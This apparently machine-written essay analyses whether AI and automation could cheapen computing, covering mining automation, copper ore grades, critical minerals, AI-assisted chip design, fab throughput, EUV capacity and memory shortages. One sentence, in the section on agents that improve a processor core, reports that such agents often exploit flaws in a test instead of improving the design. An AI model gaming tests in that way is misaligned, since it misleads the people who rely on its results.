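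Battery-powered haulage is less advanced outside China. Caterpillar (2026) announced in June that BHP and Rio Tinto had spent three months testing two battery-electric trucks at a mine in the Pilbara. Battery power matters for costs because a driverless diesel truck saves wages but still burns diesel.

People still do plenty of work at automated mines. Mechanics and welders maintain the machines, crews repair the haul roads, and controllers supervise everything from a distance. S&P Global's 2023 article shows workers at a BHP iron-ore mine cleaning solar panels by hand, a job that mining companies hoped to give to robots. MINE cites a projection by an Australian skills body that the number of truck drivers, welders and flame cutters will fall by more than 10% by 2028. Most of those jobs will remain unless the fall is much larger than that.

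None of these systems needed an AI that can do a human's whole job. Mining companies can therefore get some of the savings from automation before the digital workers Karnofsky describes exist, which leaves less for those workers to save.

### Why cheaper mining need not mean cheaper metal

In the first half of 2026, Rio Tinto's Pilbara mines produced iron ore for $25 a tonne, and the company sold its standard ore for $105, according to Argus Media. Part of that gap is the cost of delivery to China, which is included only in the price. If wages were a third of the $25, eliminating them would save about $8 a tonne, or 8% of the price.

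Rio Tinto would have little reason to pass even that on to buyers. The price of a metal depends largely on costs at the most expensive mines needed to meet demand. Suppose buyers want all the ore from three mines, which produce it at $25, $60 and $100 a tonne. The price has to stay at about $100, or the third mine will close. If the first mine's owner cuts its cost to $17, the price remains $100 and the owner earns $8 more per tonne.

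Automation would make ore cheaper if it lowered costs at the third mine, or if it let the first two expand until nobody needed the third. Both seem likely with enough time and competition. But the third mine is the least able to pay for automation, and the first two would need more ore in the ground, and more railways and ports to move it, before they could expand that much.

Other costs can also hide the savings. Rio Tinto's Pilbara mines are among the most automated in the world, yet their cost per tonne rose by $0.70 in a year. Argus reports that a stronger Australian dollar added $2.10 and higher diesel prices added another $0.80, while productivity improvements offset part of the increase.

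### Poorer ore and slow-to-open mines

Mining companies usually dig up the best deposits first. Binder reports that the average grade of mined copper ore (the percentage of copper in it) has fallen from roughly 2% in 1900 to roughly 0.5% today. Producing a tonne of copper therefore takes about 200 tonnes of ore, up from about 50.

Halving the grade means digging, crushing and grinding twice as much rock. Binder assumes that the capital a mine needs per tonne of copper rises in proportion:

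capital per tonne of copper ∝ 1 / grade

The rule covers the stages up to concentrate, a powder of about 30% copper. It leaves out smelting because a smelter receives the same concentrate whatever the grade of the ore. One study that Binder cites, covering 34 metals and the whole supply chain, implies a smaller rise in energy use than his rule does, only about 50% when the grade halves. Another, covering only mining and milling, finds a steeper rise than his, since poorer ore also needs finer grinding.

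He then asks how far grades would fall if the economy grew. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take about as much copper as people have mined so far, roughly 800 million tonnes. Larger economies would have to mine lower-grade deposits. The ore column below is calculated from the grades, assuming that mines recover all the copper.

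| Size of the economy | Grade of the poorest ore in use | Ore per tonne of copper | Mining capital per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% (average) | 200 tonnes | 1 |
| 2 times today's | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.4 times today's |
| 5 times today's | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2 times today's |
| 10 times today's | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3 times today's |

The last row is doubtful. Conventional processing is practical only down to about 0.2% copper. Below about 0.1%, the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of common rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder himself thinks smooth extrapolation probably breaks down at ten times today's economy. Copper may also run out. If each doubling needs as much copper as he supposes, growing the economy tenfold would require about 7 billion tonnes of new copper, but he estimates the world's total resources,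 including undiscovered deposits, at 5 to 6 billion tonnes.

Falling ore grades could easily cancel the savings from robots. If robots cut the cost of handling a tonne of rock by a third, the saving per tonne of copper would be gone once the grade had also fallen by a third, to 0.33%. On Binder's figures, that would happen soon after the economy had doubled.

Copper's main substitute is aluminium, which is far more abundant. Binder notes that an aluminium conductor needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large and heavy. The extra bulk is acceptable in a power line or substation but more awkward in a crowded server cabinet. Smelting aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne, so switching would ease the shortage of good copper ore but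 increase demand for power. The option to switch still limits how expensive copper can become. Iron should not be a problem. The worst iron ores in use have about half as much iron as the best, so even a tenfold increase in mining would raise the capital needed per tonne by at most 40%.

In the nearer future, mining companies may not be able to open copper mines fast enough. S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) projects that demand will rise from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040, and that supply could be 10 million tonnes short. Mining companies including BHP, Rio Tinto and Freeport-McMoRan supported the study, as did Google, but the International Energy Agency also expects a shortfall. It forecasts that existing and announced projects will leave a gap of about 25% in 2035, down from the 30% it projected previously. Both gaps are estimates of how much copper would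 be missing if nothing changed. In practice, the price would rise until some buyers used less copper and some miners produced more.

In a copper shortage, data centres would probably still get what they needed. Morgan Stanley expects them to use 740,000 tonnes of copper in 2026, about 2.1% of world demand, according to SMM's *AI Data Centers as a "Super Engine" for 2026 Copper Demand* (2026). If the price of copper tripled, the one-gigawatt site would cost only 2 to 3% more to build, so its owner could easily outbid a house builder or a carmaker. But data centres also depend on power grids, which need a lot of copper.

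Robots could build a mine faster, but construction is only part of the time it takes to open one. A new copper mine often takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production. Its developers have to drill the deposit, study the effects on water and land, obtain permits, agree terms with the government and people living nearby, and raise the money. Digital workers could write the environmental studies in days, but they couldn't speed up a court case or make a community agree to a mine it doesn't want. Binder's growth model assumes that money spent on structures is tied up for six months on average, which seems far too short for a new mine unless governments change how they approve mines.

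### Cheap materials that are hard to replace

Like T-glass, several minerals make up a tiny part of a computer's cost, yet a shortage of them could stop production.

Gallium is used in efficient power-conversion parts and in the lasers that send data through optical fibres, which often contain germanium. AI chips seem to need very little of either element. Falk and colleagues list neither among the 32 elements in the A100, although one of their procedures was designed to detect gallium. But data centres as a whole are becoming large buyers of gallium. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030* cites an IEA forecast that their gallium needs in 2030 will equal 11% of world demand in 2024, compared with 2% each for copper and silicon.

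Producers can't just mine more gallium when its price rises. According to the IEA, they recover gallium mainly as a by-product of aluminium and zinc production, and germanium as a by-product of zinc and coal. Suppose a refinery earns 99% of its revenue from aluminium and 1% from gallium. If the price of gallium triples, the refinery's revenue rises by only 2%, too little to justify making more aluminium. The refinery can extract more of the gallium that already passes through it, but once it recovers all of that gallium, its output depends on the demand for aluminium, even if robots make mining cheaper.

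A fast-growing economy would need more aluminium and zinc anyway, and producing them would yield more of their by-products. Miners could also extract ore specifically for a by-product. Binder considers this for dysprosium, a rare-earth element used in powerful magnets for motors, including motors that robots might need. If magnet demand rose to five to ten times today's level, miners might have to process 50 to 100 times as much other material as dysprosium, and stockpile or throw away what they couldn't sell. That would be very wasteful, but cheap robotic labour would make it more affordable, so automation could help a good deal here.

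More mining is not much use without refineries. According to the IEA, China refines over 90% of the world's gallium, graphite, manganese and rare earths. Other countries have announced rare-earth mines that could produce nearly 50,000 tonnes a year by 2035, but the refineries they plan could handle less than 40,000, and their plants for making metals, alloys and magnets only about 18,000. If mines were automated first, the extra ore would have to wait for a refinery or go to China.

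Governments can also cut supply on purpose, and many of the materials that the IEA ranks as most at risk are already under some form of export restriction. After the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the biggest producer of the battery metal cobalt, introduced export quotas, the IEA raised its projected cobalt supply gap from just over 15% to over 25%. Cheaper mining there would not have helped foreign buyers, because the quotas limited how much cobalt could leave the country. Robots might help by making it cheaper to build mines and refineries elsewhere, though these would need permits too.

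The supply of high-purity quartz and helium depends more on geology. Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles of very pure quartz, because impurities from an ordinary container would spoil the crystal. Much of the best quartz comes from a few mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Robots could dig there faster, but a second source would require another suitable deposit or a cheap way to make equally pure quartz artificially. Chip factories use helium to cool wafers. It comes mostly from natural gas fields, and only some fields contain enough to be worth separating.

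Chipmakers can guard against some of these shortages by stockpiling. They need so little gallium and germanium that several years' supply would be cheap. Helium is harder to stockpile because it escapes through tiny gaps and has to be kept under high pressure or at a few degrees above absolute zero.

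## How far can AI take over chip design and research?

Metals make up so little of a computer's cost that robotic mining would hardly change its price. Research can lower the cost of computing by much more than its own share of that cost. Nvidia's R&D is about 3% of the yearly cost of a data centre, but if engineers double the speed of a chip that costs the same to make and run, each operation costs half as much.

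Different companies do different parts of this research. Chip designers such as Nvidia decide which circuits go on a chip and how to arrange them. Chipmakers such as TSMC do process research, finding ways to print smaller circuits with fewer defects. Their suppliers invent new materials and machines, such as ASML's lithography machines, which print the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light.

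*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) points out that a factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks. An improved lithography machine has no effect until ASML has built it and a chipmaker has installed it, and discoveries in materials science can take much longer to reach a factory. Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to take over chip research later than software research. Chip specialists pass on much of their knowledge to apprentices in person, which leaves little for AI to train on, and many of their experiments need physical equipment.

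### From an idea to a working chip

A new top-of-the-range chip costs well over $400 million to bring to market and occupies hundreds of engineers for 18 to 36 months, according to Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*. They work for Verkor, a company that develops AI for chip design, so they have some reason to stress how slow the usual method is. The project goes through roughly these steps:

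| Step | What it involves | Computer work only? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Deciding what the chip must do, how fast, and which units it needs | Yes |
| Code | Describing the circuits in a language such as Verilog | Yes |
| Verification | Simulating the code to find mistakes | Mostly; engineers also load designs onto FPGAs, reprogrammable chips that can imitate other chips |
| Layout | Turning the code into logic gates, then placing and wiring them | Yes |
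| Tape-out and fabrication | Sending the finished layout to a factory, which makes the first chips | No |
| Testing | Running software on the first chips and ordering a corrected version if necessary | Partly |

Engineers often estimate that verification accounts for more than half of the total spending. A single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars, so they can't make a chip just to see whether it works.

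Nearly all of the engineering before tape-out is therefore desk work, which fits Karnofsky's claim that digital workers could do the R&D virtually. But the direct saving would be small for a popular chip. If Nvidia spreads $400 million over 5 million chips, the design costs $80 per chip, compared with a production cost of $6,400. (Nvidia's whole R&D budget is much larger per chip because it also pays for software and future products.) If only 50,000 chips were sold, the same design would cost $8,000 per chip, so cheap design would mostly help companies that want a chip of their own.

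### AlphaChip and the dispute over layout

Google has used AI for chip layout since 2020. A layout contains large blocks called macros, many of them memory, among a great many tiny logic gates. Where the macros are placed affects how long the wires are, and longer wires slow the chip and increase its power use.

Google's AlphaChip learned to place macros by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a score. It divides the chip into a grid and places the macros in the cells one at a time. A conventional algorithm then arranges groups of logic gates around them. The score combines wire length, how tightly the components are packed and how crowded the wiring becomes. These are quick to calculate, whereas the chip's actual speed and power use become clear only after a much slower detailed layout.

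In *Nature* in 2021, Google's researchers reported that their AlphaChip method took less than six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. Google then used it in real chips. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in their successor, Trillium, and 7 in Google's Axion processor. Each layout covers one block of a chip.

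Other researchers doubted that the method was better than older ones. A group including Andrew Kahng compared it with simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it keeps. According to Communications of the ACM, the group concluded in 2023 that annealing and human experts beat Google's method in most of the cases they tested.

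Goldie and colleagues replied that the test was unfair because the group had not first trained AlphaChip on other blocks. They consider learning from earlier blocks its main advantage. On one open-source processor, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without this training to approach the result it could reach in 6 hours with it. They also objected that the group used 26 parallel processes to collect experience where Google used 512, and 8 GPUs where Google used 16. In their view, the group also stopped training too early and used test cases based on older 45- and 12-nanometre technology.

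Kahng's group has since repeated the work to answer these objections, in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023; the current version covers events up to late 2025). They trained the model both from scratch and starting from Google's pre-trained version. They used 256 collection processes, doubled the recommended length of training and added 7-nanometre test cases, but kept to 8 GPUs because Google's published advice suggested that this was enough. They also improved their annealing program. Annealing and the human experts still did better than reinforcement learning, and used far less computing.

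Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is hard for outsiders to check. In a blind internal study in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial layout program on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat another on 15 and lost on 1, but the software licences forbid Google from publishing the comparison. Madden, a critic, told *Communications of the ACM* that if AlphaChip worked, Google could run the public benchmarks itself. *Nature* investigated complaints about the original paper and upheld it, adding a clarification of the paper's methods.

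AlphaChip's layouts are probably good, because Google is unlikely to put bad ones into chips its business depends on. But the claim that they beat a well-tuned conventional program has not held up outside Google. Whether they do makes little difference to the price of computing, because a better way to place macros would save only some engineering time and perhaps a little power.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to select the ones that help. It removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, and Google's chip designers confirmed that the circuit still gave correct results. But Google DeepMind acknowledged that its ordinary design software had found the same saving at a later step, so AlphaEvolve's change probably made the chip no better than it would have been anyway.

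### Agents that write and check designs

AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve each improve one part of a design. Newer systems are agents, language models that can work through several steps in a row by running design software, reading the results and trying again. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of the field, similarly distinguishes AI that helps with a single calculation from AI that manages the work. Most of the agents' designs exist only in simulation or on FPGAs.

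Verkor's agent, also called Design Conductor, designed a small processor in 12 hours from a 219-word description. It wrote the code, tested it against a standard simulator of the processor's instructions, and produced a complete layout. The processor's calculated clock speed was 1.48 GHz, a little short of the 1.6 GHz target. Krishna and colleagues compare its performance to that of a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011. Verkor used an academic model of 7-nanometre technology and didn't manufacture the processor.

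Without its memory, the processor would take up about 0.003 square millimetres, while a logic die in an AI chip can cover about 800. Large chips repeat the same units many times, so the difference in difficulty is smaller than the difference in area, but it is still enormous. The agent also made some elementary mistakes. It once treated Verilog like ordinary software and reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster. Correcting this with measurements took extra time. Krishna and colleagues think experienced human architects will remain critical, though they predict that teams with such agents could finish the most complex chips in 3 to 6 months.

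A Berkeley experiment better shows what agents can add to a mature design. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) had agents improve an open-source processor core that researchers had been developing for more than a decade. In each round, the agents studied records of how the core ran, proposed changes, wrote the code and received new measurements. The researchers kept the tests out of the agents' reach, because agents often exploit flaws in a test instead of improving the design.

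At first the researchers scored each design only by how much work it did per clock tick. The agents raised this by 74%, but they also made the slowest chain of logic 2.5 times as long. The clock would have had to slow down by the same factor, making the core slower overall than the original. Once the score included clock speed, the agents found a design that did 85% more work per tick with a 27% faster clock. It ran a standard set of programs 2.34 times as fast as the original, though its circuits took up a third more area.

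The final run took less than a month, although building the system had taken many months. Some of the agents' work looks like good engineering. For example, they found that memory requests were queuing because different parts of the cache gave them the same ID numbers. Fixing this cut the time spent waiting for memory by 7 to 32%, depending on the program. Their ideas came from existing research on processors, so the work is better evidence of skill than of invention.

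The 27% gain in clock speed applies to an old 130-nanometre process whose details are public. When Cui and colleagues tried the design on a commercial 16-nanometre process, its slowest chain of logic was about 14% longer than the original's, so its clock would be slower. Overall, the core would be only about 1.6 times as fast as the original. The agents could not try to fix this, because confidentiality agreements prevented the researchers from showing them the details of the 16-nanometre process. A chipmaker could give its own agents those details, so it should get better results.

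Startups make larger claims on weaker evidence. According to *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, the startup Architect Labs says its system took an AI chip called Redwood from a written specification to a working FPGA version in under two weeks. On the FPGA, Redwood generated 12.1 tokens (short pieces of text) per second with a small language model, compared with 28 on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano. The company predicts 49 tokens per second for a manufactured version, almost exactly what Redwood would achieve if its clock ran at about 1,000 MHz instead of the FPGA's 250. Nobody can be sure the chip will run that fast until the company makes it.

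Such predictions can shrink, as they did for another of the company's designs. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports that in simulation, Frostbite, a processor with a new kind of instruction set, did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional core. On programs that the agents had not used to tune the design, the figure was 3.83. The clock speed fell from 800 MHz in an early estimate to 500 MHz in the final layout. Architect Labs says it can't legally name the core it used for comparison, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

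Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the established suppliers of design software, also have agents. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) warns that all the claimed speed-ups come from the suppliers or their customers, and are often measured against different baselines. The agents propose changes, older, well-tested programs check those changes, and people still make the main decisions. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote and verified a processor that ran on an FPGA, but a person set the goals, suggested the main directions and approved the work.

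### An AI-assisted chip in the laboratory

OpenAI has gone further by making an AI chip, Jalapeño, with help from its own models. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had taken the chip from initial design to tape-out in nine months with the chip company Broadcom. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from hiring the team to the tape-out in November 2025. Both are fast, but the whole project, from the start of design work in mid-2024 to the first deployment planned for the end of 2026, would take about 30 months, well within the usual range. Most of the chips now scheduled for production are due at the end of 2027.

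It is hard to tell how much of the speed came from AI, because OpenAI also had an experienced team, plenty of money and Broadcom's help, and nobody ran the same project without AI. OpenAI says that AI made the matrix units, which multiply large tables of numbers, 10% smaller in area and another type of arithmetic unit 8% smaller. When the chip was announced, Tom's Hardware noted that the extent of AI's role was unclear.

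The chip seems to be very good. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports 1.5 to 1.9 times the peak output per watt of Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers and the tests didn't cover the full benchmark. They think Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are a fairer comparison, and they find Jalapeño and Rubin about equal on cost. Part of Jalapeño's cost advantage over older chips comes from OpenAI paying Broadcom's profit margin instead of Nvidia's higher one. If AI makes it easier for newcomers to design competitive chips, lower profit margins could reduce the price of computing more than the savings on design would.

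AI can also improve the programs that run on a finished chip. OpenAI reports that AI-written code for the Jalapeño chip ran selected parts of one language model 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Such gains need no new hardware, so they can spread almost immediately.

Faster design doesn't make fabrication faster. OpenAI's engineers had been testing actual chips for three months by August, nine months after tape-out, so making and packaging the first ones must have taken about six months. Getting from initial design to the first chips took 15 months, nine of which were spent on design. If AI had cut the design time to one month, the total would still have been seven months.

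### Why process research is slower

A process engineer usually has to try a new etching recipe to find out whether it makes better transistors. The factory runs test wafers through its machines, and the engineer measures the results and changes the recipe. An experiment on a few steps may take days. But to see how a change affects finished chips, the engineer has to wait for the wafers to go through hundreds more steps, and a full run takes around three months at an advanced factory.

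If engineers spend a month after each run analysing the results and planning the next one, they can complete three rounds a year. An AI that did this work instantly would allow four, an increase of only a third. It could speed up research further by choosing better experiments or running more of them at once, but every extra wafer takes time on machines that could otherwise make chips for sale. At $17,000 a wafer, a batch of 25 finished wafers is worth $425,000.

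New machines take even longer. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers began mass production with EUV only around 2019. Engineers had to develop the light source, mirrors, light-sensitive chemicals and masks (the plates that carry the pattern), and test them together. Better ideas would have shortened this work, but engineers would still have had to build each new version.

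Secrecy would slow an outside AI system too. A chipmaker's records of failed experiments are probably the best training data for process research, and TSMC has little reason to share its records with a company that might help its competitors. TSMC could train its own system, but only on its own records.

### How far can simulation replace experiments?

Simulation works well when engineers understand the parts and only need to know how they behave together. OpenAI's simulator of the Jalapeño chip predicts its performance to within 5% of measurements on real hardware. AI can therefore do much of chip design on computers and needs a factory only at the end.

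Chipmakers also simulate parts of the manufacturing process, calculating how light passes through a mask, how atoms spread through silicon and how the resulting transistor should behave. Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* lists an agent for process simulation, device simulation and mask design. An AI that ran thousands of simulations could reject most bad manufacturing recipes before anyone tried them on a wafer.

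But these simulations depend on measurements from real wafers, and they become less reliable as recipes differ more from those the factory has tried. A new chemical may react in unexpected ways. Rare defects are especially hard to predict, because a defect that ruins one transistor in a billion would almost never appear in a simulation of a few thousand.

An AI system could make this problem worse by searching through more recipes. If a simulator has errors, the recipes that score best will often be the ones it overestimates most. The Berkeley agents' design, for example, lost its gain in clock speed when the researchers changed the process. Simulation can reduce the number of wafers needed per discovery, perhaps by a lot, but I know of no evidence that it can replace the final tests.

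### What does more research buy?

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping Moore's law going takes far more research than it used to. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They calculated the number of researchers that chip companies' R&D spending could have employed at skilled workers' wages.

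This sounds discouraging, but chips improved enormously over the same period. The returns to research, r, are the number of times chip performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, which is all the research done so far:

r = doublings of performance / doublings of cumulative research

At one doubling every two years, transistor density, which stands in here for performance, doubled about 21.5 times over the period the data cover, 1971 to 2014. Research per year grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings (2^4.2 ≈ 18). If research had been growing at a similar rate before 1971, the cumulative total also grew about 18-fold. The returns are then 21.5 / 4.2, or about 5. Davidson and colleagues also give about 5, measuring performance in operations per dollar.

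Chip research effort grew 18-fold in 43 years, or about 7% a year. At that rate, all past research adds up to about 15 years of work at today's level. If the world suddenly had ten times as many chip researchers, and ten times as many wafers and machines for their experiments, each year would add another 10 years of work at today's level.

| Years after the increase | Cumulative research, in years of today's effort | Doublings with ten times the research | Doublings at the old rate of growth |
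|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 35 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 45 | 7.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 115 | 14.7 | 4.8 |

After a year, cumulative research has grown by a factor of 25/15, or 0.74 doublings. That gives 5 × 0.74 = 3.7 doublings of performance, so chips would be about 13 times as good. Progress then slows, because each doubling of cumulative research takes longer than the last. In the tenth year, performance grows by only about 0.7 doublings, not much faster than before.

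Digital workers would add researchers but not the wafers and machines that research also needs. If people and equipment matter equally, so that research depends on the square root of each, ten times as many researchers with the same equipment would do about 3.2 times as much research. The first year would then bring 1.4 doublings instead of 3.7. If the laboratories were already full and every discovery needed an experiment, the extra researchers would add even less.

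The figure of 5 may be too high for the future for other reasons too. Some of the past improvement probably came from experience in making more chips, but the calculation attributes it to research. Ten thousand copies of the same AI researcher might also have many of the same ideas. Davidson and colleagues agree that the figure would fall if only the thinking part of research increased, and as chips approached physical limits, but they still expect more than one doubling of performance for each doubling of research.

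### The room left

Energy is one of the clearest limits on chips. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the cooling system must remove, and many data centres cannot get more power quickly. A chip that does more operations per joule (the energy of one watt for one second) can do more computing with the same power supply.

Physicists know a minimum for ordinary computing. Landauer's principle says that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

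E = k × T × ln 2

k is Boltzmann's constant, a fixed number that relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, E is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A B200 that performs 2.2 × 10^15 operations per second on 1,200 watts uses about 5.5 × 10^−13 joules per operation, enough to erase 190 million bits at the minimum energy per bit. One operation has to erase many bits, and if it erases between a hundred and a thousand, chips could in theory become roughly 200,000 to 2 million times as efficient.

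Davidson and colleagues similarly estimate that chip technology could improve by a factor of about a million before reaching Landauer's limit. They expect only about a hundredfold improvement within the current kind of technology. Today's transistors need enough voltage to switch reliably, they leak current, and every signal has to charge a wire. Getting much closer to the limit would probably take a different kind of device, and developing one would require the slow research on materials and machines that AI is least able to speed up. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond the limit, but nobody has built a competitive computer that way.

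A hundredfold improvement is 6.6 doublings, which would take about 14 years at the old rate and a little over two years with the tenfold increase in research. The later rows of the table are therefore doubtful unless researchers also invent a successor to today's transistors.

Computing could still become cheaper after chips stopped becoming more energy-efficient, since electricity is only about 7% of the yearly cost of a data centre. But if every other cost per operation fell by 90% and the electricity cost per operation stayed the same, electricity would make up 43% of the total.

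## What limits the making of chips, and what could automation change?

Chip factories, known as fabs, are already among the most automated workplaces in the world, so there is less work left for robots to take over than in a mine. The companies that run fabs still can't keep up with demand, and most of the reasons have little to do with how many people work on the factory floor.

### A wafer's journey through the fab

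A wafer enters the fab as a blank disc of silicon and leaves covered in chips. Machines build up the circuits in layers, and each layer goes through roughly the same cycle:

1. A machine deposits a thin film over the whole wafer.
2. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical.
3. A lithography machine projects the pattern from a mask onto the coating.
4. A developer washes away the part of the coating that the light has changed.
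5. An etching machine removes the film where the coating has gone, or an implanter fires atoms into the exposed silicon to change how it conducts.
6. Other machines strip off the remaining coating, clean and polish the wafer, and measure the result.

An advanced logic chip has about 80 patterned layers, which take more than 1,000 steps to make. EUV machines print the finest layers, and older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines print the rest. Engineers usually estimate 1 to 1.5 days per layer, or about three to four months for the whole wafer. Testing, cutting and packaging take several more weeks.

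A wafer spends much of its time in the fab waiting for a free machine. Better scheduling could shorten the queues, but this would raise output only temporarily. If a fab starts 100,000 wafers a month and each takes three months, about 300,000 wafers are inside at any time. Cutting the time to two months would yield a one-time gain of 100,000 finished wafers. After that, the fab would again finish 100,000 a month, because its busiest machines limit how many wafers it can process.

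### Little labour on the floor, much more behind it

In a modern fab, small vehicles carry wafers in sealed pods of 25 along rails under the ceiling. Robot arms move the wafers in and out of each machine. Keeping people away from wafers saves wages and also protects the circuits, because people shed particles that ruin them. Most of the remaining staff maintain the machines or study the data they produce.

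The wage bill is correspondingly small. TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025), which models the cost of individual machines and process steps, puts labour at less than 2% of the cost of a wafer and equipment at well over two-thirds. It finds that a wafer costs TSMC less than 10% more to process in Arizona than in Taiwan, even though labour costs differ by roughly 200%. If that means American workers cost three times as much, the difference would add at most 4% to the cost of a wafer.

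Robots that did all the fab's work for free would therefore save only two per cent, or $350 on a $17,500 wafer. A wafer yields enough logic dies for about 19 of Nvidia's B200 chips, so the saving would be less than $20 on a chip that sells for around $35,000.

However, the price of equipment also includes the wages of the people who built it. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, kept about 44% of its revenue as operating profit, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The other 56% covered its costs. If half of those costs end up as wages, either at ASML or at its suppliers, labour accounts for 28% of the price of a machine. It would then account for about 19% of the cost of a wafer, assuming other equipment is similar. The one-half share is a guess, but even if it were only a quarter,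 these wages would still be several times the fab's own wage bill.

Digital workers could do some of this work, such as engineering and purchasing, without robots. Assembly is harder to automate. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML ships only one every five or six days. Ordinary factory robots pay off when they repeat the same movement thousands of times, so assembling these machines would need robots that can do many different tasks well.

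Cheaper assembly also might not lower the price of the machines, because ASML has no competitor in EUV and could keep most of the savings. ASML sets prices according to what a machine is worth to the customer, and Tom's Hardware reports that it has just finished negotiating new prices with its main customers. Buyers will start to feel the effect in 2027.

### How far the EUV machines stretch

ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025. ASML (2026) said in July that it had capacity for around 65 in 2026, planned to add 30% in 2027 and was studying another 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. By October, the company had concluded that this would not be enough. In *ASML Holding NV* (2026), a transcript of its results interview, chief executive Christophe Fouquet says it is looking for ways to expand capacity further, especially from 2028.

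Capacity grows faster than the number of machines because newer machines process more wafers an hour. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts that the 30% increase in 2027 would add roughly 45% in wafer capacity, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a machine-made transcript. The next model will expose 260 wafers an hour, up from 230. ASML also sells upgrades that add capacity to customers' existing machines without taking up more floor space.

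The calculation below tests whether EUV machines limit the supply of AI chips today. Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook* estimates that the world will make about 20 million AI chips in 2026, at about 20 per wafer. The calculation assumes that every chip carries as much memory as a B200, which needs 64 memory dies of 3 gigabytes each, and that a wafer yields 350 usable memory dies. It also assumes that each EUV machine averages two-thirds of its rated 230 wafers an hour, or about 1.34 million exposures a year.

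| | Logic dies | Memory dies |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers needed for 20 million AI chips | 1.0 million | 3.7 million |
| EUV exposures per wafer (assumed) | 20 | 5 |
| Total exposures | 20 million | 18 million |
| EUV machines needed | 15 | 14 |

On these rough assumptions, 29 machines could print a year's supply of AI chips, less than half the number ASML is shipping in 2026. The machines last for many years, so earlier ones are still in use. Phones, PCs and ordinary servers use most of the world's EUV capacity, and chipmakers could move some of it to AI chips if customers paid enough.

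This slack would not last long if demand kept doubling. Doubling the output of AI chips every year would take 29 more machines in 2027 (about a third of those ASML plans to ship that year), 58 in 2028 (over half) and 116 in 2029.

A new generation of machines, called High-NA EUV, can print finer patterns in one exposure where today's machines need several. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel has exposed more than a million wafers with them. Samsung plans to use them in mass production from 2028 and TSMC from around 2030. Fouquet says the programme began more than ten years ago.

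### Memory is the tightest limit in late 2026

The table also shows why memory has become a problem. An AI chip's memory takes up nearly four times as much wafer area as its logic, and newer chips carry more memory than the B200. High-bandwidth memory also needs more wafer area per gigabyte than the ordinary memory in PCs, so moving production to it reduces the total memory the industry can make.

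In March, Chey Tae-won, chairman of the group that controls the memory maker SK Hynix, said the industry's supply of memory wafers was more than 20% below demand. Adding wafer capacity would take at least four to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026). In July, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history and that demand would exceed the company's capacity even beyond 2030, according to CNA's *SK Hynix CEO sees worst-ever memory supply shortage in 2027* (2026). When it reported results in October, the company again warned that the shortage could last through 2030.

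Micron, an American competitor, doesn't know when supply will catch up. It expects the industry's shipments of memory and storage chips to grow by a low to mid-20s percentage in each of the next two years, and shipments of high-bandwidth memory to grow faster, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit* (2026). At 23% a year, shipments would be about 50% higher after two years. Micron still expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026.

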